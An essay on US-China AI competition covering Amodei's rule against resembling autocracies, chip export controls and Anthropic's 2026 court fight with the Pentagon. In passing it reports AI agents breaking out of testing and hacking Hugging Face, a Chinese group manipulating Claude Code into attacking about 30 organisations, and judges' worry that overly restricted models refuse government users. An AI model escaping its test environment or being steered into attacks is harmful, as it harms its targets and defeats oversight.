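In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. AI weapons and surveillance tools take few people to run, so officials could get around safeguards that depend on many people's cooperation. He therefore wants democracies to use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

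He applies the rule to four tools that he thinks favour autocracies. He calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines". He considers fully autonomous weapons and AI that plans strategy harder cases, because democracies may need them to defend themselves, and he asks for extreme care and guardrails against abuse. The rule is the clearest statement of the resemblance argument by anyone running a frontier AI company. Three cases show that it is less clear about what an agency may do in a particular situation.

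China uses AI to hack other governments, and an American agency that does the same becomes more like China. Amodei nonetheless wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". His rule seems to be that a government should not use AI against its own people, who can vote it out or protest against it. It cannot be that democracies should avoid the methods autocracies use. The rule is defensible, but it leaves foreigners with no protection. Amodei warns of an AI that could read all the world's electronic communications, yet the rule would still permit an agency to do this to everyone outside the United States. The agency would also read many Americans' messages, because people write to relatives abroad.

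The rule ought to be strongest for domestic data analysis, where it plainly forbids using AI to list everyone who disagrees with the government. Amodei also thinks the law has gaps. He writes that the government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the Constitution, and that AI could now transcribe and interpret them all. Anthropic added in a statement of 26 February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

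A counter-intelligence office might buy a year of phone-location data for one city to find out who visited a Chinese agent's flat. The office has a real suspect, but the data covers everyone's movements, so officials could disagree about whether this is ordinary detective work or mass surveillance. Comparing the office with China doesn't settle the question, because Chinese police can demand such records and don't need to buy them. In his June essay, Amodei dropped the comparison and proposed closing the "data broker loophole" by law. A judge could apply that rule without knowing anything about China.

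Propaganda abroad is the most difficult of the three. Amodei's red line covers "domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda", and it is unclear whether "domestic" applies to both. He later suggests that mass propaganda with powerful AI could in some cases be a crime against humanity, and he makes no exception for foreign audiences. Yet degrading an autocracy from the inside would usually involve trying to influence its people. A truthful news service in Mandarin seems acceptable on any reading of the rule. But an AI companion that befriends millions of Chinese users and slowly turns them against their government would do to them what he fears China might do to Americans. Forbidding such a companion would mean that democracies give up a weapon their rivals may use, while allowing it would mean that "more like our autocratic adversaries" refers only to how democracies treat their own citizens.

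The limit set by this phrase also depends on how China behaves. If Beijing's surveillance becomes harsher, a democracy could go further than it does now and be no more similar to China than before. Nitze's 1950 proviso about excessive measures had a similar weakness. Amodei partly addresses this by calling for legislation, perhaps a constitutional amendment, and for oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

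He gives a better test in the same essay. His main fear about drone armies is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", meaning that a handful of people could use force without needing anyone else to cooperate. That test would rule out a secret database run by six officials, even if no autocracy had ever built one. It also explains what is wrong with the Chinese practices the rule is meant to exclude. The comparison with China adds some moral force, and perhaps some political support, but the test identifies which practices to exclude.

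### Karp on surveillance and a Chinese lead

In November 2025 Karp told Mike Allen of Axios that Americans should accept a lot of risk from AI. On surveillance, he conceded that there were "huge dangers" but said that "you will have far fewer rights" if America does not lead. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable to China Winning* quotes the interview at length, but the headline is the site's summary, not a quotation from Karp.

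He argued that either the United States or China will dominate AI and that each would set very different rules, so a danger that exists under both cannot be a reason to hold back. Things will go right and wrong either way, he said, and the question is for whom. According to UnHerd, he also thought that American strength improved the world's chances of survival and that the main danger of a Chinese lead was the loss of privacy. He said some tracking is necessary to stop a suspected terrorist or paedophile, but extending it to "normal citizens" would be "surveillance of the kind that no one wants".

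This is milder than the headline, but it goes further than Kennan or Amodei would. They treat becoming like the rival as a form of defeat, while Karp considers it a harm to be weighed against the greater harm of losing.

If the choice were between two dominant powers, he would have a strong case, because Americans, unlike Chinese citizens, can sue their government and vote it out. The privacy claim is plausible too, since an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own could be used to open Americans' private files. Anthropic makes a similar point about one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, warning that if a Chinese company had developed one first, Beijing would have had a way into critical American infrastructure.

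"Far fewer rights" is a bigger claim than that. The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the American government, would still apply if China led in AI. For Americans to lose rights at home, China would have to conquer or coerce the United States, or Americans would have to become dependent on systems that Beijing controlled. Amodei takes the first possibility seriously and explains how it might happen, while Karp mostly asserted it in the interview.

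The argument also depends on surveillance of Americans contributing to the lead, which is its weakest part. A law that stops police from buying location data does not delay the training of a new model. Karp treated the risk of building AI quickly and the risk of using it against the public as one, but only the first plausibly has to be accepted to stay ahead.

His own limit is also hard to keep in practice. Software that finds a suspect by linking phone records, bank transfers and licence plates has to search the records of people who are not suspects. The difference between tracking terrorists and tracking ordinary citizens depends on who may run a search, for what reason, and who checks the logs afterwards. Those are questions for courts and legislators, and pointing out that China would be worse doesn't answer them.

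Gizmodo's writer points out that Karp profits from the choice he recommends. Palantir does sell the kind of software at issue, which is a good reason to want these details from him. The article is less fair in leaving out the limit he set on tracking ordinary people.

### Slowing down in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that nobody had a way to enforce an agreement. On 12 September he called on AI companies to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

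The rivalry had not eased in those eight months, but the AI systems had become more alarming. During testing, OpenAI's agents had broken out and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

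OpenAI first presented China as an opponent, then as a possible partner, and then largely stopped mentioning it in its arguments. In May 2026 the company backed a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that such an organisation should be able to coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September Altman told Axios (2026), without mentioning China, that OpenAI would from then on "be paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety".

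Lehane's article a week later did not name China either, though it mentioned American leadership several times. In 2025 OpenAI had treated rules as a handicap in the race, but Lehane argued, much as Navigating AI Risks had, that safeguards would help America lead because people adopt technology they trust. He gave no evidence that distrust was holding adoption back.

Anthropic still centred its argument on China but drew a different conclusion. In June it said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but would require companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify (News Times, *Anthropic suggests pause of global AI development*, 2026). As of 7 December, Amodei still supported a pause only if it was verifiable and included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026).

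Amodei went from saying in January that China made a slowdown impossible to making a pause conditional on China by December. The two positions have the same practical effect until someone can verify a Chinese pause, but negotiators can try to meet a condition. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The Adolescence of Technology* had already asked how anyone knew that rivals would refuse a slowdown if a group of countries seriously bargained for one. Amodei asserts in that January essay that they would refuse, but cites no attempt to find out.

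Amodei's September essay made such bargaining harder. He called for a slowdown, but he also asked Washington not to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). To Beijing, a proposal for everyone to be careful while China loses access to chips looks like a plan for the United States to win. Amodei would reply that American companies can slow down safely only because the United States is ahead.

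American supporters of the race were also unhappy. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argued that Anthropic had spent years warning that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe, so it was badly placed to complain when listeners concluded that the US can't safely slow down.

OpenAI made one promise that does not depend on what China does. Lehane wrote that the company will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, as its safety framework requires. OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

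## Chip export controls and the lead they are meant to buy

The United States tries to stay ahead of China in AI mainly by controlling chip exports. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised processors. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best ones, and factories can produce them at scale only with machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send the most capable chips to China. The rule also covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

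### The rules at the start of December 2026

The effect of a licensing rule depends on how officials treat applications. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it let sales resume. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export the more powerful H200 and began to judge them case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer, stayed off limits.

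Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022 and score a little under 16,000 each. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

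Congress was meanwhile preparing to write stricter limits into the defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three measures to the bill.

| Measure | Target | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
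| AI Overwatch Act | Chip sales to China | Bans Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking machines | Gives allies 150 days to match American controls; requires US permission to service restricted machines in China |

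How much these measures achieve will depend on their details. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that the version a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" audits, which smugglers could prepare for, and would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection about predictable audits does not depend on legal expertise.

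The bills gained momentum in November after news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers said this made tighter laws more likely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that his company had followed the rules. The affair explains some of the bills' timing but is little evidence of whether the controls work.

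### Denying chips or selling them

People on both sides of the dispute over chip sales cite the contrast with an authoritarian China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was "alarmed" that the administration was allowing some chip sales. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called giving China any advantage "nonsensical", according to Roll Call.

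Two witnesses gave senators the fuller argument. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, warned of "personalized state power", in which AI lets a government combine a person's voice recordings, movements, purchases and medical records to track or coerce them. He feared that Beijing would use AI to remove the remaining restraints on its power and then export the result. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made a similar case in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He described a contest "between systems of government, not peoples", a distinction that Third Way's remarks about Confucian culture had blurred.

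The controls are better suited to some of these dangers than to others. Police in Xinjiang had their detention software before the controls began, and a network of face-recognition cameras can run without Blackwell chips. A chip shortage is more likely to limit a system that reads and interprets everyone's messages, because that takes a great deal of computing. Chhabra's most concrete example comes from Anthropic, which found in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its Claude Code tool into attacking about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The hackers were using an American model, so the case supports Chhabra's separate request to keep Chinese companies away from such models more than it supports limits on chip sales.

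Nvidia's Huang has argued that licensed chip sales to China preserve American influence and that restrictions could help Huawei, China's leading chip designer, build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Stephan Lang, a former American diplomat, told Roll Call that China uses data to monitor its citizens and uses networks to suppress dissent. He concluded that the United States should export more of its own technology so that other countries adopt American systems and the approach to privacy behind them.

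Chhabra and Feith also want the rest of the world to use American AI, so the disagreement is about China. Selling there creates influence only if Beijing accepts being dependent. Chhabra says it will not, because the party aims to make other countries depend on China while replacing its own imports. Consistent with his view, China had received no H200s by April 2026, although Washington had agreed to their sale. Feith thought some officials in Beijing might want to force Chinese developers to buy from Huawei, but that others might be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other routes. If the first explanation is right, Huawei has its protected market whether or not Washington allows sales.

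Nvidia has shifted its position, saying on 30 November that it would support efforts by Congress to limit chip transfers, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Three days later, Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill.

### Spending the lead on safety

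For AI safety, the most important argument for the controls is that a longer lead gives American developers time to test and secure their models without a Chinese company overtaking them. This turns the race argument into a reason for caution. It needs four things to be true:

1. The controls make the lead longer than it would otherwise be.
2. Extra months make the models safer.
3. Chinese developers do not use those months to catch up by copying or stealing.
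4. American companies, which compete with one another, actually use the time for safety.

There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, and executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained about shortages. But Chinese models are only seven or eight months behind American models, so the huge difference in chip production has so far produced only a modest lead.

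Smuggling is part of the reason. By the median estimate Feith cited, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The uncertainty range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad, made their models more efficient and used distillation, the training of one model on the answers of a better one.

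How long the leading country can pause AI development without losing its lead depends on its rival's pace as well as the size of the gap. Suppose the gap is seven months and Chinese developers advance as fast as American ones. If the Americans stop for three months, the gap shrinks to four months, and a second three-month stop shrinks it to one. If export controls instead held the Chinese to 80 percent of the American pace, the Americans could stop for a fifth of every year and the gap would stay the same.

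Epoch AI's figures look more like the first case, since the lead has not grown steadily since 2023 even with controls in force. Defenders can reply that the lead would have shrunk without them. Chhabra asked the senators where the United States would be if the controls had never existed. That is a fair reply, though nobody can measure the answer, but it gives more support to the claim that the controls protect the lead than to the claim that there is a growing surplus to draw on.

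A seven-month lead could give a company more time to test a finished model for dangerous skills, fix the problems it finds and protect the model from theft. The company can't do all of this work in advance. But seven months may not be enough if the problem is that nobody knows how to control systems far more capable than people.

An American company that holds a model back for testing probably gives up less of the American lead than it seems to, because Chinese developers cannot copy a model through distillation if nobody outside the company can use it. However, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argued in the testimony *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* that distillation improves models only so far and that Chinese laboratories are making real innovations of their own. Withholding a model also doesn't prevent theft or remove the danger of using a badly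 understood system inside the company.

The biggest obstacle to using the lead for extra tests is competition among American companies, which led Amodei to ask for a common legal framework. A lead over Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek does not protect OpenAI from Anthropic or Google. A company that spends three months of a seven-month lead on extra tests may lose customers to American rivals long before a Chinese developer catches up. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the extra testing to the others. The audits in Obernolte and Trahan's draft law would have applied to all the leading developers at once, but the chip controls were in a different bill.

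### Who has promised to use the time

Amodei and OpenAI both spoke in 2026 of slowing down for safety, but only Amodei connected this to the lead, in his January plan to "spend" the extra time it would provide. He later said that a pause would have to include China, which implies that he does not think the present lead is long enough to allow a pause without it.

The people who asked Congress for the controls did not ask for that bargain. A month before Amodei's essay, Chhabra told senators that the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible". On safety, he proposed voluntary standards under which developers would test models before release and publish the results. He did not suggest that American companies should ever slow down, or that the lead had any purpose except staying ahead.

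Feith said export controls were consistent with light-touch regulation at home and described them as a way to let American companies thrive. The same controls can therefore support both Amodei's case for care and Feith's case for leaving companies alone. Feith listed six bills, covering chip sales, smuggling, remote access, chipmaking machines, model theft and the equipment in American factories. As he described them, none would require American developers to use the time gained in any particular way.

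Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, came closer to wanting both limits on AI and chip controls. At Huang's hearing, she called for reining in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and for keeping American technology from the Chinese military (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But she presented the chip limits as something people could support whatever they thought of regulation. That is a good way to build a coalition, but it leaves the two goals unconnected.

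Neither Chhabra nor Feith gave an example of a company or government that had used the lead for safety. A convincing example would need a developer that delayed a model for safety reasons and could show that it did so because China was far enough behind. The delay alone would not be enough, since companies also hold models back because of cost or a shortage of chips. The government is not collecting this evidence either. BIS checks where chips go, and in announcing the November rule, BIS (2026) described it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions and did not mention using the lead for safety.

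### China's own chips and the cost to cooperation

The usual objection is that the controls push China to do without American technology. Chan accepts that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but thinks they may speed up China's chip industry over the medium and long term. He told the House committee on competition with China that Beijing had wanted its own chips for decades, but the American restrictions of 2018 to 2023 made this an urgent national effort. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies had 41 percent by 2025. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, and foundries linked to it aim to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years.

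Feith replied that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without any comparable American controls, so it would have pursued chips anyway. He argued that selling chips to China would only subsidise that effort. He is probably right about Beijing's intentions. But Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia as long as they could buy from it, and the controls brought Huawei customers that government plans alone had not. Judging by the production figures, Huawei still cannot replace the Nvidia chips those customers lost access to.

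If Chan is right about the long run, the argument about safety depends heavily on when the systems that most need careful testing arrive, because a country cannot save a lead for later. Months gained in 2026 are useful if those systems arrive in the next few years, as many people at the leading companies expect. If they arrive after China has its own chip industry, the controls will have gained time before it was needed and helped to create a rival that no longer depends on American suppliers.

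Controls may also make it harder to agree on safety with the country they target. Beijing attacked the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September it denounced Amodei's slowdown plan, which came with a request for tighter controls. Still, the two governments discussed AI in the autumn of 2026 while Washington was tightening the rules, so the controls have not ruled out talks.

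A defender could add that controls give Washington something to offer, such as chips in return for inspections. That would require the United States to be willing to trade the controls for safety. It has already made concessions on them for other reasons. Feith said the administration shelved a rule extending restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after Beijing threatened retaliation, and Meeks complained that it had used the controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations".

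## Anthropic, the Pentagon and limits on military AI

Anthropic sells its model Claude to the American military and lobbies for tighter chip controls, in both cases on the grounds that democracies should stay ahead. In early 2026 the company fell out with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over one contract clause. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since ruled on that decision, one for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon.

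### From a contract clause to a blacklist

The most detailed account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for commercial customers. By January 2026 the Pentagon's policy allowed Claude to be used for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

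That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

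Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Congress passed it in September 1950, the month Truman signed NSC 68.

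Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then posted that he was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

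He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, had written the memo justifying the label. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with the memo, in which Michael had just described Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk.

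### Amodei's two refusals

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, begins by stressing the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He then lists what Anthropic has done towards this. It was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. It gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and it campaigned for export controls on chips.

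China appears only in this part of the statement. When Amodei turns to the limits, he names no adversary and measures the Pentagon's request against "democratic values". This is a stronger argument than the one he made a month earlier, when he asked democracies not to become more like their adversaries, because it does not depend on how the adversaries behave. It is still a combined argument, since Amodei wants the United States both to win and to give up certain uses of AI. He does not claim that giving them up would help it win, only that, as far as Anthropic knows, the two exceptions had not held back the military's adoption of its models.

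He refuses the two uses for different reasons. He calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and better technology would not remove that objection, because a more accurate model would only make the surveillance more effective. He writes that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, "may prove critical for our national defense". He objects to them because he considers today's models "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and because the oversight and guardrails they need do not exist yet. He says that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make such systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

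Amodei would therefore have little reason left to object to autonomous weapons if trials showed that they made fewer mistakes than trained soldiers, and if commanders could supervise and stop them. The Pentagon knows the conditions its weapons would face, Anthropic knows how its model tends to fail, and evidence could settle a disagreement between them. Trials can't settle whether a government should compile files on its own citizens. A software company has no special expertise on that question either, though like any seller it can decline to take part.

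Anthropic blurred this distinction during the negotiations. According to Lin's order, it also gave a technical reason for the surveillance exception, saying that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the company's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and did not second-guess the department's expertise. But Anthropic maintained that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A Pentagon negotiator could reasonably have wondered whether better test results would change the company's position.

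### Buying data without a warrant

Amodei's example of why existing law is not enough is data that the government buys. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers buy and resell the records. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2018, police have generally needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. An agency that buys similar records from a broker isn't forcing anyone to hand them over, so under current law it does not need a warrant. Amodei writes that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations this way. He adds that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns and that members of both parties in Congress oppose the practice.

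Each record reveals little, but an analyst who linked a year of one woman's records could learn that she visits a cancer clinic on Tuesdays, worships at a particular mosque and went to two demonstrations in the spring. Linking records this way used to take so much work that an agency would do it only for someone it had a reason to watch. An AI system could do it for everyone in the data, and no step would require a judge's approval.

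The example shows why the phrase "any lawful use" mattered. That wording permits anything the law does not forbid, so gaps in privacy law would let the Pentagon assemble the files Amodei describes without breaking the law or the contract.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon answered that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. It also said it did not intend to use Claude for that purpose or for fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If both are true, the exceptions protected nobody and only showed distrust of the customer. The legal claim is true of tapping phones without a court order, but not of building files from purchased records. And if the Pentagon had no plans that the exceptions would have prevented, it is unclear why it could not sign them.

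Hegseth responded by accusing Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument, and it is itself an appeal to democracy, since nobody voted for Amodei. Another company might also refuse for worse reasons. For example, a chipmaker with large sales in China could decline to support the defence of Taiwan. Amodei fears a state in which a handful of people can use force without anyone else's cooperation, and a supplier that can refuse makes that harder. But voters cannot remove a supplier that uses its position badly, so his worry about concentrated power also applies to companies like Anthropic.

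Michael's most practical evidence concerned speed. He told the court in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. An officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to return a call. Michael also said an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin noted that the record did not show what the executive's concern was, that Michael had identified no attempt to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection. Commanders could still worry about the next operation. The country was at war with Iran, and the military had used Claude in that war, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*.

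In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to the uncertainty that follows when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

People who make the race argument add that Chinese commanders do not have to bargain with a supplier over such limits. This is a better reason to reject the limit on weapons, which could weaken American forces, than the limit on surveillance. A ban on compiling files about Americans would not weaken the navy in the Taiwan Strait. Any harm would be to the hunt for foreign spies inside the United States, and Amodei supports lawful counter-intelligence in his statement.

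None of these arguments explains why Hegseth barred every military contractor from unrelated business with Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many to choose from, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Ending the contract would have been enough to get an AI model without exceptions to the officers who needed one, and the wider ban did nothing more for them.

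The government's lawyers later described a much narrower measure, telling Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. They also said the label did not stop contractors from using Claude as a tool to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary of the case.

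The resemblance argument also applies to the threats. Forcing a company to supply its AI to the military without conditions, or punishing it across the economy for refusing, is close to what American critics say Beijing does to Chinese companies. Third Way had warned that investors fear arbitrary crackdowns of that sort. The comparison has limits, because Anthropic could sue the government, and a judge ruled against a serving president.

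### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Congress wrote it after worrying in 2010 about foreign components in the supply chain, and in its 2012 instructions the Pentagon described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, dates from 2018 and applies across federal procurement, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Challenges under it go directly to the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

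In the early rulings, Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the label under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The final rulings differed in the same way.

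| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Measures reviewed | The label under that law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | The label under that law |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Security risk | Claude no riskier than other models | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's finding |
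| Notice | Anthropic had no chance to respond before the penalty | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest it |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Lin's ruling relies heavily on the weakness of the government's evidence. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. According to the evidence before her, Anthropic hands over a finished model and afterwards cannot see what military users type, alter the model or switch it off. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin held that this was unlawful retaliation for speech and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and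 retaliate against government critics".

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, concluded that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because it supports regulating AI (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In an April order, the court had already called the refusal the "impetus" for the label, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Katsas also said that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in a military operation "deeply sobering", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds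 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

That fear is reasonable, but it is only loosely connected to the clause in dispute. The two exceptions were written promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, so they could not make a model stop in the middle of a battle. A model stops because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests or put a filter around it. The government's main example was a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one built for government, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Deleting the two exceptions would not by itself have changed how any version of Claude responds. The worry also applies to other suppliers' models, as Judge Neomi Rao implied at the May hearing when she said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg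 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's ban for the rest of the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

The two courts still disagree about why Hegseth acted, and each seems partly right. A customer has good reason to stop buying from a supplier that refuses a contract term, which supports Katsas on the Pentagon's own purchases. That refusal does not explain the wider bans or the posts about arrogance and betrayal, which support Lin. Katsas's reading of the 2018 law is harder to accept, because Congress wrote these laws with sabotage in mind, and Anthropic, unlike a saboteur, had stated its limits openly in the contract. The third judge,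 Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented on whether the company fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

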